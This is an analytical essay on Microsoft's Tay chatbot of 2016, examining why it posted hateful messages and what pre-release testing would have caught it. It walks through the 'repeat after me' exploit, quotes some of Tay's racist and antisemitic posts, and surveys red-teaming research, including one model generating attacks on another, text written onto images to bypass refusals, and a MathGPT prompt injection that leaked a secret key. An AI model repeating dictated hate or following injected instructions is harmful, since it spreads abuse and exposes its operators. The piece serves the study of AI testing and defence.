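# Microsoft Tay (2016) as a lesson for testing AI systems before release

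## What was Tay, and what happened to it in March 2016?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company withdrew it about 16 hours later, after users got it to post racist and sexist messages. People who write about testing and releasing AI systems have cited the episode ever since, usually as a warning against releasing a system without first working out how the public might abuse it.

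Much of that writing is about red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers or difficult users to try to make a system fail. Developers often include it in pre-release testing, which means all the checks they carry out before the public can use a system. The usual explanation of Tay's failure is that it was learning online and Twitter users poisoned its data. Online learning means continuously updating a model from its ongoing conversations, with no review in between. Data poisoning means feeding a system bad material to learn from so that it later behaves badly. Some of the evidence fits this explanation and some does not, and Microsoft's public statements contain too little detail to settle the question.

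### A bot for 18- to 24-year-olds

Microsoft's Technology and Research group developed Tay with the team behind the Bing search engine. The work took place in the Future Social Experience lab, an experimental group led by Lili Cheng, according to a profile of her on Microsoft's site. The developers gave the bot the voice of a 19-year-old American girl who wrote in slang, memes and emoji. They targeted Americans aged 18 to 24 because these were "the dominant users of mobile social chat services in the U.S.", according to the official site, as reproduced by Snopes (2016). The stated purpose was research into "conversational understanding", using playful conversations with large numbers of young people as material. Microsoft already had a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and hoped Tay would be similarly popular in English.

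Users could chat with Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, and it also had a presence on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*. They could also send it photographs to caption, and it described a selfie of Cheng, then 51, as the "cougar in the room". Tay's language came mainly from anonymised public data, but Microsoft added material from a writing staff that included improvisational comedians, so its conversation combined machine learning and scripted material from the first morning.

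Microsoft promoted Tay mainly with the claim that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, had used nearly the same words in a pre-launch interview quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. The slogan was ambiguous about what would improve. On the official site, the sentence went on to promise a more "personalized" experience, and Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Tay could also store a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, postcode and relationship status if the user volunteered them. A bot can do all of that for one user without changing how it talks to anyone else. Online learning goes much further, because what one user teaches the system can then appear in its conversations with strangers. Journalists tended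 to interpret the slogan as a promise of online learning, as did the users who set out to teach Tay things.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's first tweet was a drawn-out hello to the world, and its early posts were cheerful and a little odd. Within hours, people were sending it misogynistic and racist remarks, and Tay was posting similar ones back. Once users saw how easily they could get these replies, others joined in, and word spread on 4chan and 8chan, two anonymous message boards, as BuzzFeed News reported. Many of the worst posts came from a "repeat after me" command that made Tay publish whatever text the user supplied, but Tay posted others without that command.

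The news agency AFP, in *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016), reported that Tay had posted support for Nazis, sexual comments, and insults aimed at women and black people. Other posts denied the Holocaust or called for genocide. When a user asked in an otherwise unremarkable conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay's posts were also inconsistent. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also posted "i love feminism now".

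Some posts attacked real people. Zoe Quinn, a game developer, was a frequent target of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game industry. Quinn published a screenshot of an insult that another user had prompted Tay to tweet, and criticized Microsoft's engineering more than the trolls. In a tweet quoted in The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), Quinn wrote that designers have failed if they are not asking themselves "how could this be used to hurt someone," which is also the question a red team starts from.

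Tay's replies about Gamergate are also the best evidence that Microsoft's staff stepped in while the bot was still live. Users had been trying to get Tay to endorse the campaign, and it once answered one of them with "i think i do". Then it began to answer questions about Gamergate with one of a couple of almost identical replies, which condemned the campaign and called for equal treatment of all genders. It appeared to The Washington Post's reporter that the team, which had an editorial staff, was steering the bot back towards what it had intended. Some Twitter users suspected the same and protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because somebody could have written the replies before the launch, though that would not easily explain why Tay had earlier answered differently.

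Just after midnight Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". The Verge counted more than 96,000 tweets, which is about 100 a minute over 16 hours. No editorial team could have read them all before they appeared. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets and was still deleting them on the morning of 24 March, when the Gervais tweet disappeared while the Post's reporter was writing about it.

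The deletions make the case harder to study. Tay's output survives mostly in screenshots taken by people who were picking out the most shocking posts. An unknown proportion of the 96,000 total was harmless chatter. The surviving record is therefore good evidence that Tay could produce shocking messages, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how often it did. A screenshot of Tay's reply alone also doesn't show whether the user had just told it to repeat something.

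### The apology of 25 March

Microsoft's account of the failure shifted within two days. One early statement presented Tay's inappropriate responses as a by-product of learning, "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". Another, which a spokesperson gave to AFP on 24 March, blamed users for a "coordinated effort" to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, wrote in a blog post that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (quoted in Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

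Lee's post admitted more than Microsoft's earlier statements had. Lee wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay but had still made a "critical oversight". The post also continued to blame outsiders, now in the language of computer security, saying that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Both claims can be true, since the attackers could have exploited a weakness that Microsoft had missed. But readers who focus on the attack will blame Twitter and may overlook the question of why no tester had tried the same thing first.

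Lee did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked, as The Washington Post pointed out. The company also declined to tell NPR, the American public broadcaster, how it had written Tay's algorithm, according to Spokane Public Radio (2016). Outsiders therefore could not check whether Tay had learned from its attackers or had merely followed their instructions. The word "coordinated" is also hard to assess. The activity on 4chan and 8chan shows that some users egged one another on, but it does not show how many of the offensive posts came from them and how many came from people who had seen a funny screenshot and wanted one of their own.

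Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent", and added that nobody could foresee every misuse without learning from mistakes.

### The accidental return, and Zo

Five days later, on Wednesday 30 March, Microsoft switched Tay's Twitter account back on while it was still fixing the earlier problems. The company said this was an accident, according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016). Tay posted that it was smoking cannabis in front of the police. It also repeated the line "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Meyer (2016) reported that this went on long enough to take over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The Star's figure, hundreds of profiles, is much smaller because it counts the accounts Tay wrote to, while Meyer's counts the followers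 who had the messages in their feeds.

The line reads like a stock reply for users who send messages too quickly. Meyer observed that Tay was sending messages to itself as well as to several other accounts, which would explain the loop. Each message mentioned Tay's own account, so the program probably treated it as a new message that had arrived too fast and needed an answer. Microsoft made the account private that morning, and Snopes noted that by 31 March the public could no longer see any of Tay's tweets.

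This second failure gets less attention than the first, perhaps because it involved no reported attack. A red team looking for hateful output could easily have missed the fault, but a more routine check might have caught it, such as feeding the bot its own messages or making sure that a system under repair had no connection to a live account.

Microsoft never put Tay back into service. In December 2016 it released a successor, Zo, first on Kik and later on other services, including Facebook Messenger and GroupMe. Zo avoided subjects that might cause offence, and critics complained that it did so crudely. It refused to engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, favourable or not, but would discuss Christianity. The avoidance was also unreliable. In 2017, in a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a reporter that the Qur'an was violent. Microsoft shut Zo down in 2019,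 one service at a time.

### What Microsoft's leaders said Tay had changed

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke about Tay on stage within days of its withdrawal. He argued that a bot should extend what people can do and be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful. "Tay was not up to these marks", he said, so it was going back to the drawing board. Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards* reports that Microsoft was also announcing tools for developers to build their own bots, and that Nadella was calling bots the new apps. This gave the company a commercial reason to present Tay as an exception.

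Nadella gave a fuller answer in a September 2016 interview with Quartz, saying that one of the biggest lessons of Tay was that AI has to be "resilient to attacks". Engineers already build software to withstand floods of traffic meant to knock it offline, and Nadella wanted the same resilience against a "corpus attack", which "tries to pollute the corpus so that you pick up the wrong thing". A corpus is the text a system learns from, so Nadella was describing data poisoning. The remark implies that Tay had learned from its attackers, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because Nadella moved straight from Tay to AI in general and gave no detail of how the bot worked.

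In the same interview, Nadella called Tay a prototype and a research project, and said the media no longer distinguished between a prototype and a released product. He conceded that a company that experiments in public cannot deny that its experiment is out there. The episode had led Microsoft to ask what quality assurance should mean for such a system, and in particular whether to launch on a public corpus straight away or "in a different corpus first and watch".

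By the time Nadella's book *Hit Refresh* came out in 2017, the emphasis had moved from the attackers to the company. At the London launch, Nadella said, "We have to take accountability," and added that the episode had "really influenced our design principles" (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). He said Microsoft needed to be able to foresee such attacks and was working on how to test that an AI system behaves properly and stays under control.

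These are statements of intent from the person with the most reason to protect the company's reputation, and they mention few procedures. Some institutional change did follow. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes Tay as a wake-up call for a company that until then had little internal process for governing AI development. About three months after Microsoft withdrew Tay, Nadella published an article in the online magazine *Slate* on the safeguards AI development needs, and ITPro traces a line from it to Microsoft's current policies. In 2017 the company set up the Aether Committee, an internal body that advises it on AI ethics. The timing is consistent with Tay having prompted these changes but doesn't prove it, since other large technology companies drew up AI principles in the same few years without a similar incident.

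## What made Tay post offensive messages, and which tests would have shown it?

Microsoft never published how Tay composed its replies, so outsiders have had to infer what went wrong from tweets, screenshots and a few company statements. They have proposed three causes: the repeat-after-me command, the text Microsoft built the bot from, and online learning from abusive users. All three could have contributed, and a test that catches one of these faults can easily miss the others.

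### The repeat-after-me command

BuzzFeed News reproduced an exchange in which a user called @pinchicagoo tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark. Tay declined, replying that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then started a game of "repeat after me" and supplied the remark, and Tay posted it. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, described the same pattern in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). He wrote that Tay would first acknowledge the order by promising to do its best, and that the user would later take a screenshot of only Tay's last message, which hid the fact that the user had dictated it.

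Tay's refusal shows that some safeguard caught the subject when the user raised it in conversation, but the same subject got through when the user dictated it. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions prepared replies on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner, whom a police officer had put in a chokehold. The prepared replies probably covered ordinary conversation, and the command probably bypassed them. Vulgarity filters would have helped little even if they checked dictated text, because a user can deny the Holocaust without swearing.

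In a 2016 post on the blog Exploring Possibility Space, Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed how users found the command. The first thread about Tay on /pol/, 4chan's politics board, opened at 11:00 on 23 March. For almost six hours, people there baited the bot more or less at random, which got plenty of laughs but, in Thomas's reading, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the command by accident, and by 16:55 somebody had posted instructions on 4chan with an example showing that it worked.

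Thomas and Ottenheimer both think this was a rule-based command, a hand-written instruction that makes a chatbot answer a certain kind of input with a set kind of reply. Thomas reasoned that a program trained to chat would not naturally follow an order exactly, and guessed that developers had written the rule for their own use and forgotten to remove it. Ottenheimer compared it to a shop's card terminal that still accepts its engineers' test cards.

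In a second post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas attributed the rule to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot whose public rule files have entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". When Thomas tried a public version of ALICE, it echoed text after "repeat this" but answered "repeat after me" with three dots. Chatbot developers were evidently familiar with echo commands, but this doesn't show that Tay's came from ALICE.

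Microsoft may also have left the command in deliberately. BuzzFeed News called it a game and described another playful function, in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and posted a message over it. Users tried this on photographs of Donald Trump and then of Hitler. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, a 2025 paper on releasing chatbots, lists one result, a photograph of a Nazi leader that Tay had captioned "swag alert".

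The same test would have worked whether the command was a leftover or a feature. A tester lists every command the bot obeys, gives each one text or pictures that the bot must never publish, and checks what it posts. The output filter has to run just before posting, so it checks dictated sentences and photo captions as well as the bot's own replies. The tester also needs to compile the list from the code and the rule files, because a list based on the product's documentation would have left out this command, which Thomas called undocumented.

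This is closer to routine quality assurance than to red teaming, a distinction Thomas made at the time. Microsoft's apology implied that it had tested too little against trolls. Thomas thought it more likely that ordinary checks had failed to find and remove a developer's rule, but acknowledged that this was an extrapolation made without access to Tay's code or test results.

### Bad source material

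Tay also posted offensive messages that nobody had dictated. The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity argued in *TayAndYou* that the bot was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". He wrote that most of the replies that drew attention for being clever or offensive were almost exact repeats of older text. His main example is a witty-looking reply that duplicated a tweet from a month earlier.

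Merity guessed that Tay used a recurrent neural network, a kind of model that writes a reply one word at a time, following patterns in the text it was trained on. If it fits that text too closely, it reproduces whole sentences from it. Google had recently built a conversational model of this kind and trained it on film and television subtitles. When it was asked what was immoral, its output was "the fact that you have a child". Merity thought the model was generating film quotes more or less at random, though journalists treated such answers as the machine's opinions. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's first post, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, said it was really a search engine. Nobody has verified this claim, but a program that looks up stored replies would also produce near-copies of old tweets.

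Merity's example is good evidence that some of Tay's replies came from existing text, because the tweet dates from February and users first met Tay on 23 March. It is weaker evidence about the offensive replies, because the example is a joke and Merity gave no count of how many hateful posts had an older original. New America pointed out that Microsoft described its source material only as "public data", so nobody else can check either.

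Tay's reply about Ricky Gervais fits this explanation well. Thomas found the conversation in Google's cache and saw no repeat-after-me command before the reply. The reply looked to Thomas like a typical machine-made sentence that had wrongly combined Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. Thomas suggested that if asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have used the same pattern to say that he learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. In a worse case that New America discusses, a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied that it was made up and added a clapping-hands emoji. New America attributes this reply to word associations, which Tay could have picked up from its original material or from users' later messages.

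Two checks before launch would have tested for this. In the first, testers search the source text for slurs, conspiracy theories and names such as Hitler's, then remove what they would not want the bot to say. Merity recommended this as a minimum, arguing that no public relations department would want its human staff tweeting about Hitler. In the second, testers generate many replies and read a sample, since unobjectionable sentences can still combine into something like the Gervais reply. They can also compare the sample with the source text to see how often the bot is copying.

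Testers who read a random sample of replies need a large one to find rare failures. If one reply in 10,000 is hateful, a bot that posts 96,000 tweets, as Tay did, will publish about nine or ten hateful ones. But a tester who reads 1,000 random replies has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none of them, and would need to read roughly 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Testers can do better by asking about subjects where a bad answer is likely. For example, on the first day of testing, someone could have asked Tay, "Did the Holocaust happen?"

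### Learning from abusive users

The third explanation, which most people know, is that abusive users taught Tay to be hateful. The ideal evidence for this kind of online learning would be a phrase that Tay had never used before attackers sent it, and that Tay later used in a reply to a stranger who had not asked for it.

The case that Tay learned its offensive messages from users rests largely on Microsoft's slogan about Tay getting smarter and on press reports that took it at face value. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay absorbed hate speech as it learned, until it began to "regurgitate" it unprompted. Snopes reported that Tay used people's replies on Twitter to form new thoughts and sentences. Even MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), which objected to using the word "learning" for Tay, described a system designed to incorporate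 text from its users. Some reporters were more careful. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned, since users had goaded it into many of the remarks.

*AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025), a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, has an anecdote that is closer to the ideal evidence. A troll told Tay that Jews "prolly did 9/11", and Tay soon tweeted the accusation as a fact, in different words. If the troll's message caused the tweet, Tay had done more than parrot. But the case study does not establish that link. Another user could have dictated the tweet, and Ethics Unwrapped notes that the repeat-after-me command made it particularly easy to get Tay to post such messages.

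Thomas at first believed the learning explanation. The original post claimed that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse and remix it, and that further abuse reinforced it. Later that day Thomas searched for examples, found none, and added a note saying that paragraph was probably wrong. As far as Thomas could tell, Tay repeated the text once and people then spread the screenshots. Thomas could not search exhaustively because Microsoft was deleting tweets, but this is the only published attempt to check the claim in which the writer reports what they looked for and failed to find.

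Users baited Tay for nearly six hours before anyone found the command, which is also slight evidence against online learning, although a system might need more abuse than that before it changed. Microsoft may instead have meant to use batch retraining, which means collecting conversations, filtering them, and updating the model later. In that case, the advertising would still have been true, and Tay might have gone offline before the model was trained on anything its users typed.

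To test for online learning, Microsoft could have run a private copy of Tay with simulated users for at least as long as the real launch lasted. Most of them would chat normally, while a growing minority sent abuse and tried to teach the bot slogans. Every half hour, new accounts that had sent no abuse would ask a fixed set of questions. Testers would compare the answers with those of a second copy that had talked only with friendly users. If only the attacked copy gave the new accounts hateful answers, the bot was passing abuse from one user to another. Testers would have to turn off the repeat-after-me command, or dictated posts would obscure the result. A short session with a single tester would not reveal the fault, because it builds up over many conversations. In 2016 the simulated users would have had to be scripted accounts or many hired people, but AI models can now fill that role.

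### Which explanation is best supported?

The strongest evidence is for the repeat-after-me command. Screenshots show people using it, and The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest came from copying users' words. Ottenheimer went further, writing that dictation was "almost always" the cause in the tens of thousands of tweets examined. That may be right, but Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, and "almost always" still allows for exceptions such as the Gervais reply.

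Bad source material better explains the replies that users did not dictate. This explanation requires only that Microsoft trained Tay on public text and filtered it poorly, and Merity found at least one reply whose text predated Tay. Online learning is also a possible cause, but nobody has published a traceable case of it. Thomas accepted that trolls can corrupt a bot this way, and cited a developer whose chatbot turned "casually racist" within a day or two of going live. The developer searched the logs and found that one vitriolic person was responsible. Microsoft could settle the question by searching Tay's logs, if it kept them.

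Reference works nevertheless treat the learning explanation as established. MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states that attackers used the repeat-after-me function to skew Tay's dataset, and that Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. This is essentially the claim that Thomas made and withdrew. In October 2020, Microsoft released the catalogue's forerunner, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with MITRE and other organisations, announcing it in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). An early version of the matrix's *Case Studies Page* has an entry headed "Tay Poisoning". Its only source is Peter Lee's apology, which does not explain how Tay learned, so the entry does not clearly confirm the explanation on Microsoft's behalf.

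Research papers published in 2025 repeat the story without qualification. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* uses Tay as its example of deliberately poisoned training data. *Decoding the Black Box* says that malicious users exploited weaknesses in Tay's "learning algorithm". *Chatbot Deployment Considerations* says the bot trained itself on offensive messages, and lists the tweet about smoking cannabis in front of the police among the results. Tay posted that tweet on 30 March, during its accidental return, when nobody had reported an attack. A developer who relied on these accounts would sensibly guard the training data but might not think to list the bot's commands.

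### What Microsoft says it tested

Microsoft tested Tay before launch. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions to make talking to it "a positive experience". Lee gave no numbers and did not describe the conditions, so readers cannot tell how much of this testing was hostile.

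The stated aim of Microsoft's testing suggests that much of it did not involve people trying to make Tay misbehave. Even a large and diverse user study can consist of people who are being polite to a new product. It shows whether they enjoy the conversation, which is useful, but they have little reason to look for a way to make the bot deny the Holocaust. However, the prepared replies on Eric Garner suggest that somebody at Microsoft had expected users to raise inflammatory subjects. The team seems to have thought more about which subjects users would raise than about the different ways they could make Tay say what they wanted.

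Microsoft also had a reassuring precedent in XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot. XiaoIce had been running since 2014, mainly on the social networks WeChat and Weibo, according to a TechRepublic article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures. Fortune reported that on Weibo alone it chatted with 15 million of its 40 million followers. According to BuzzFeed News, Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without anything like what happened to Tay.

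XiaoIce's record was weak evidence of how a bot would fare on American Twitter. Fortune explained that XiaoIce had learned its language from a heavily censored web, and that local watchdogs would probably have shut down trolls who tried to draw it into offensive conversations. Even with millions more conversations there, Microsoft would have learned very little about how a bot would fare without that censorship. Lee described the American launch as a test of whether such a bot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". That difference was also a reason to repeat the safety tests from the beginning.

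### Could Microsoft have foreseen it?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Tay's failure could have been foreseen. They define "learning software" as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Developers of ordinary software test it against a specification and then release code that stays fixed, so they can usually trace and repair errors. Learning software keeps changing after its release, often inside a neural network that its developers don't fully understand. It will therefore always have weaknesses like Tay's, and its developers should expect behaviour they cannot predict in detail. The three had published similar warnings in 2008 and 2011, and in the second they wrote that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

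They conclude that developers should test such software thoroughly in a controlled environment before releasing it to the public. Microsoft should have recruited volunteers, regulated what they could say to Tay, and varied the conditions to see how its responses changed. They also think that people should have checked Tay's output for at least the first 24 hours. If staff had held back the offensive posts, the attackers would not have known whether they were succeeding and would have had no audience.

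One objection to calling Tay's failure predictable is that any failure looks predictable once people know how it happened, and a team preparing a chatbot has thousands of possible abuses to consider. Lee's apology suggests a similar view by limiting the oversight to "this specific attack", although Lee also took full responsibility for not seeing the possibility in advance. The objection partly applies to Miller and colleagues. They issued their warnings years before Tay, so the warnings were not hindsight, but a warning that learning software may do something unexpected applies to every such system and does not identify what to test. Their argument also assumes that Tay was learning from its users. If a fixed command produced most of the worst posts, a bot that learned nothing would have published them too.

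But a fixed command such as "repeat after me" behaves the same way every time, so testers can find it without predicting how a neural network will develop. That weakens the hindsight defence more than it helps it. It was also predictable that strangers would try to embarrass a corporate bot. Fortune noted at the time that people had tricked a Coca-Cola bot only a year earlier, and Microsoft was launching Tay on a network where organised harassment had already taken place during Gamergate. Microsoft could have tested the command before release, even though it could not have known that a user would find it at 16:50.

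## What do red-teaming papers and guides take from Tay?

Red-teaming papers that mention Tay usually give it a sentence or two. Some cite it to show that a company can prepare for abuse and still miss something simple. Others cite it as proof that attackers poison real AI systems. The point about oversights holds whatever caused Tay's posts, but the one about poisoning depends on Tay having learned from its attackers, which is still disputed.

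### Automating the search for oversights

Perez, Huang and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind open *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) with Peter Lee's admission that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight". They argue that such oversights are hard to avoid while people write every test by hand, because this is expensive and limits the tests to cases people think of. They propose using one language model, a program that generates text, to test another.

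In their method, a "red" model writes test questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier, a smaller model that they trained for the task, flags the offensive answers. The chatbot and the red model both used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The red model's only instruction was the start of a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone". It wrote 500,000 different questions, and the chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7 per cent). Few of the questions were offensive themselves.

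The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the red model when its questions drew offensive replies and penalising it for drifting too far from its original writing style. Weakening this penalty made the model succeed more often but also made its questions less varied. The most successful version got an offensive reply more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" It repeatedly exploited one weakness, much as 4chan users did once they knew about Tay's repeat-after-me command.

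This method would have been good at finding faults that came from Tay's source material. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke about dyslexic people to the training text, where it appeared 546 times. They also found 1,709 replies that shared at least 13 consecutive words with the training text. Stephen Merity had found the same kind of copying in Tay by hand.

The first experiment would have missed the repeat-after-me command because it kept only inputs that contained a question mark and cut off anything after the first one. In a later experiment, the red model and the chatbot held conversations of up to 16 turns, and the red model could make statements as well as ask questions. But its instructions were to provoke the chatbot subtly "without being too toxic" itself, which conflicts with dictating a hateful sentence for the chatbot to repeat. The researchers could easily have changed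 either setting, but someone would first have had to think of testing commands.

The experiments could not test for online learning either, because the chatbot kept nothing from one conversation to the next. But in the longer conversations, its replies tended to become more offensive as the red model kept provoking it. A chatbot can therefore get worse under abuse without any change to the underlying model, and an observer could mistake this for learning.

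The paper doesn't claim that its method finds every critical oversight, and recommends using it alongside human testers. The two methods found different things. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 never appeared in an earlier set of conversations in which paid testers had tried to provoke chatbots. Of the human testers' opening questions, 36 per cent were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent of the red model's.

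### The "Tay effect" and the poisoning label

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about how to decide whether to release a chatbot, but it also names a type of harm after Tay. In the "Instigator (Tay) effect", a system generates harmful content itself. In the "Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect", named after an early chatbot that turned users' own words back on them, a system responds badly to something harmful the user has said, for example by agreeing. The paper's example is Tay's successor, Zo, which answered a claim that women exaggerate their problems at work with "Heck women:(". A third type, the "Impostor effect", covers dangerous advice, such as telling someone on strong painkillers that they can drink alcohol.

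Tay's reply about Ricky Gervais fits the Tay effect, but the posts that users dictated fit it less well. Although their text was harmful on its own, as in the Tay effect, the bot was repeating the user's words, which is closer to the ELIZA category. Dinan and colleagues think developers may be able to reduce the Tay effect with better data and modelling, but cleaner training data would not have stopped Tay from repeating users' words on command.

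Security researchers more often cite Tay as a case of data poisoning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, used it to argue that poisoning was more than an academic exercise. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) calls Tay "the canonical example" and compares it to a spam filter that retrains on its users' corrections. If enough users deliberately mislabel messages, the filter learns to misclassify them. The paper also says that poisoning a system very likely counts as "damage" under American computer-crime law. That would be harder to argue about a user who told Tay to repeat a sentence, if the system was unchanged afterwards.

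MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) also treats Tay as a poisoning case. It lists the attack on Tay's data under "persistence", its heading for techniques that let an attacker keep a foothold in a system even after a restart. This implies that Tay would have stayed hateful even if Microsoft had restarted it and blocked the attackers.

Nobody has published evidence of such a lasting effect. MITRE now cites Microsoft's apology, a magazine article and entries in two incident databases. Of these, the apology is the most likely to draw on inside knowledge of Tay, but Lee didn't explain this point in it. Tay's brief return on 30 March doesn't settle the matter either, because Microsoft had been repairing the bot.

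Another case in the same catalogue looks more like the repeat-after-me posts. MathGPT was a website that used a language model to turn maths questions into computer code, which it then ran. In 2023 a user typed instructions to ignore the maths and do something else, and eventually obtained the site's secret access key. MITRE lists this as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a system follow instructions its developer did not intend it to follow. The model followed the user's instructions without learning anything from them. Tay's users had an easier task because they had no earlier instructions to override.

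Labelling Tay a case of poisoning may have affected what companies worry about. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft asked 28 organisations which attack on their machine-learning systems would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, and six chose theft of the model, the next most common answer. The researchers thought this was "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay", and one financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its fears. That explanation is a guess supported by one quotation, and the companies could have had good reasons of their own, since poisoning is a real risk whatever happened to Tay. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* points out that troll farms publish false material in bulk, which language models may take in during training.

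Some guides for practitioners also draw too specific a lesson. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter of a security book, calls Tay one of the first examples of a "language model-specific vulnerability" and then describes the repeat-after-me feature. That feature appears to have been a hand-written rule. If so, a chatbot with no language model could have had the same fault.

### Did Tay lead to Microsoft's AI red team?

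Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018, two years after Tay, but the timing alone does not show that Tay led to it. Microsoft executives credit Tay with a broader change. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, calling Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on AI safety and ethics. Sarah Bird, who led engineering for responsible AI, told CTech in *Bird's eye view* that Tay was "a very important learning experience". The interviewer adds that Microsoft set up Bird's department because of Tay, but does not quote Bird as saying so.

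Microsoft's accounts of how the red team began do not mention Tay. A 2023 Microsoft blog post says only that the company set up the team as AI systems became more common. Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, on Microsoft's news site, reports that the team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, followed the company's usual practice of assembling security experts to look for weaknesses. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar gives academic research as the background, including a demonstration in which researchers made an image-recognition system mistake a panda for a gibbon. Microsoft's training page *What is AI red teaming?* does not name Tay either, though it gives the example of a company's social media chatbot that starts producing hate speech.

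Siva Kumar also describes "kids with a creative potty mouth" as a new kind of adversary that arrived with generative AI, but many such users had already targeted Tay in 2016. If Microsoft had founded the team in response to Tay, these users would probably have been among the first attackers it imitated. Instead, the team began with conventional security flaws and ways of fooling older kinds of machine-learning models.

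Tay may have influenced the red team indirectly if it helped bring about Aether, the AI ethics group Microsoft set up in the year after Tay, but none of these accounts mentions such a link. Ray reports that the security team joined forces with researchers led by Aether member Forough Poursabzi, who were studying whether generative AI could cause harm with or without an attacker. These accounts are also corporate recollections and need some caution. For example, Siva Kumar's column says Microsoft started the industry's first AI red team, but the 2020 paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues credited Facebook.

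### The red team's lessons, applied to Tay

The team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight lessons from that work. The main text never mentions Tay, but several of the lessons fit Tay's case closely.

One lesson is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Tay's attackers needed only the phrase "repeat after me." Researchers have developed mathematical methods that use a model's internal workings to construct an input that will break it, but real attackers rarely use them. When Siva Kumar's team looked through 4chan, Reddit and other forums, it found people sharing hand-written prompts but none of the strings of text that these methods produce.

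Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, not only the model inside it. They tested a model that accepted text and images. It usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on a picture. Tay had a similar gap, since it refused an anti-Semitic remark in conversation and then posted it as dictation. Testers who examined only Tay's language model could have missed this if separate code handled dictation. For Bing Chat, released in 2023, Microsoft tested both the underlying model, GPT-4, and the finished search product. Microsoft also advises testers to try the same prompt several times, because a model that refuses once may comply the next time.

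The red team plays ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful output is probably worse when a user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it, though most research focuses on attackers. By that standard, Tay's reply about Ricky Gervais was a more serious failure than many of the posts that users dictated, even though those posts were nastier.

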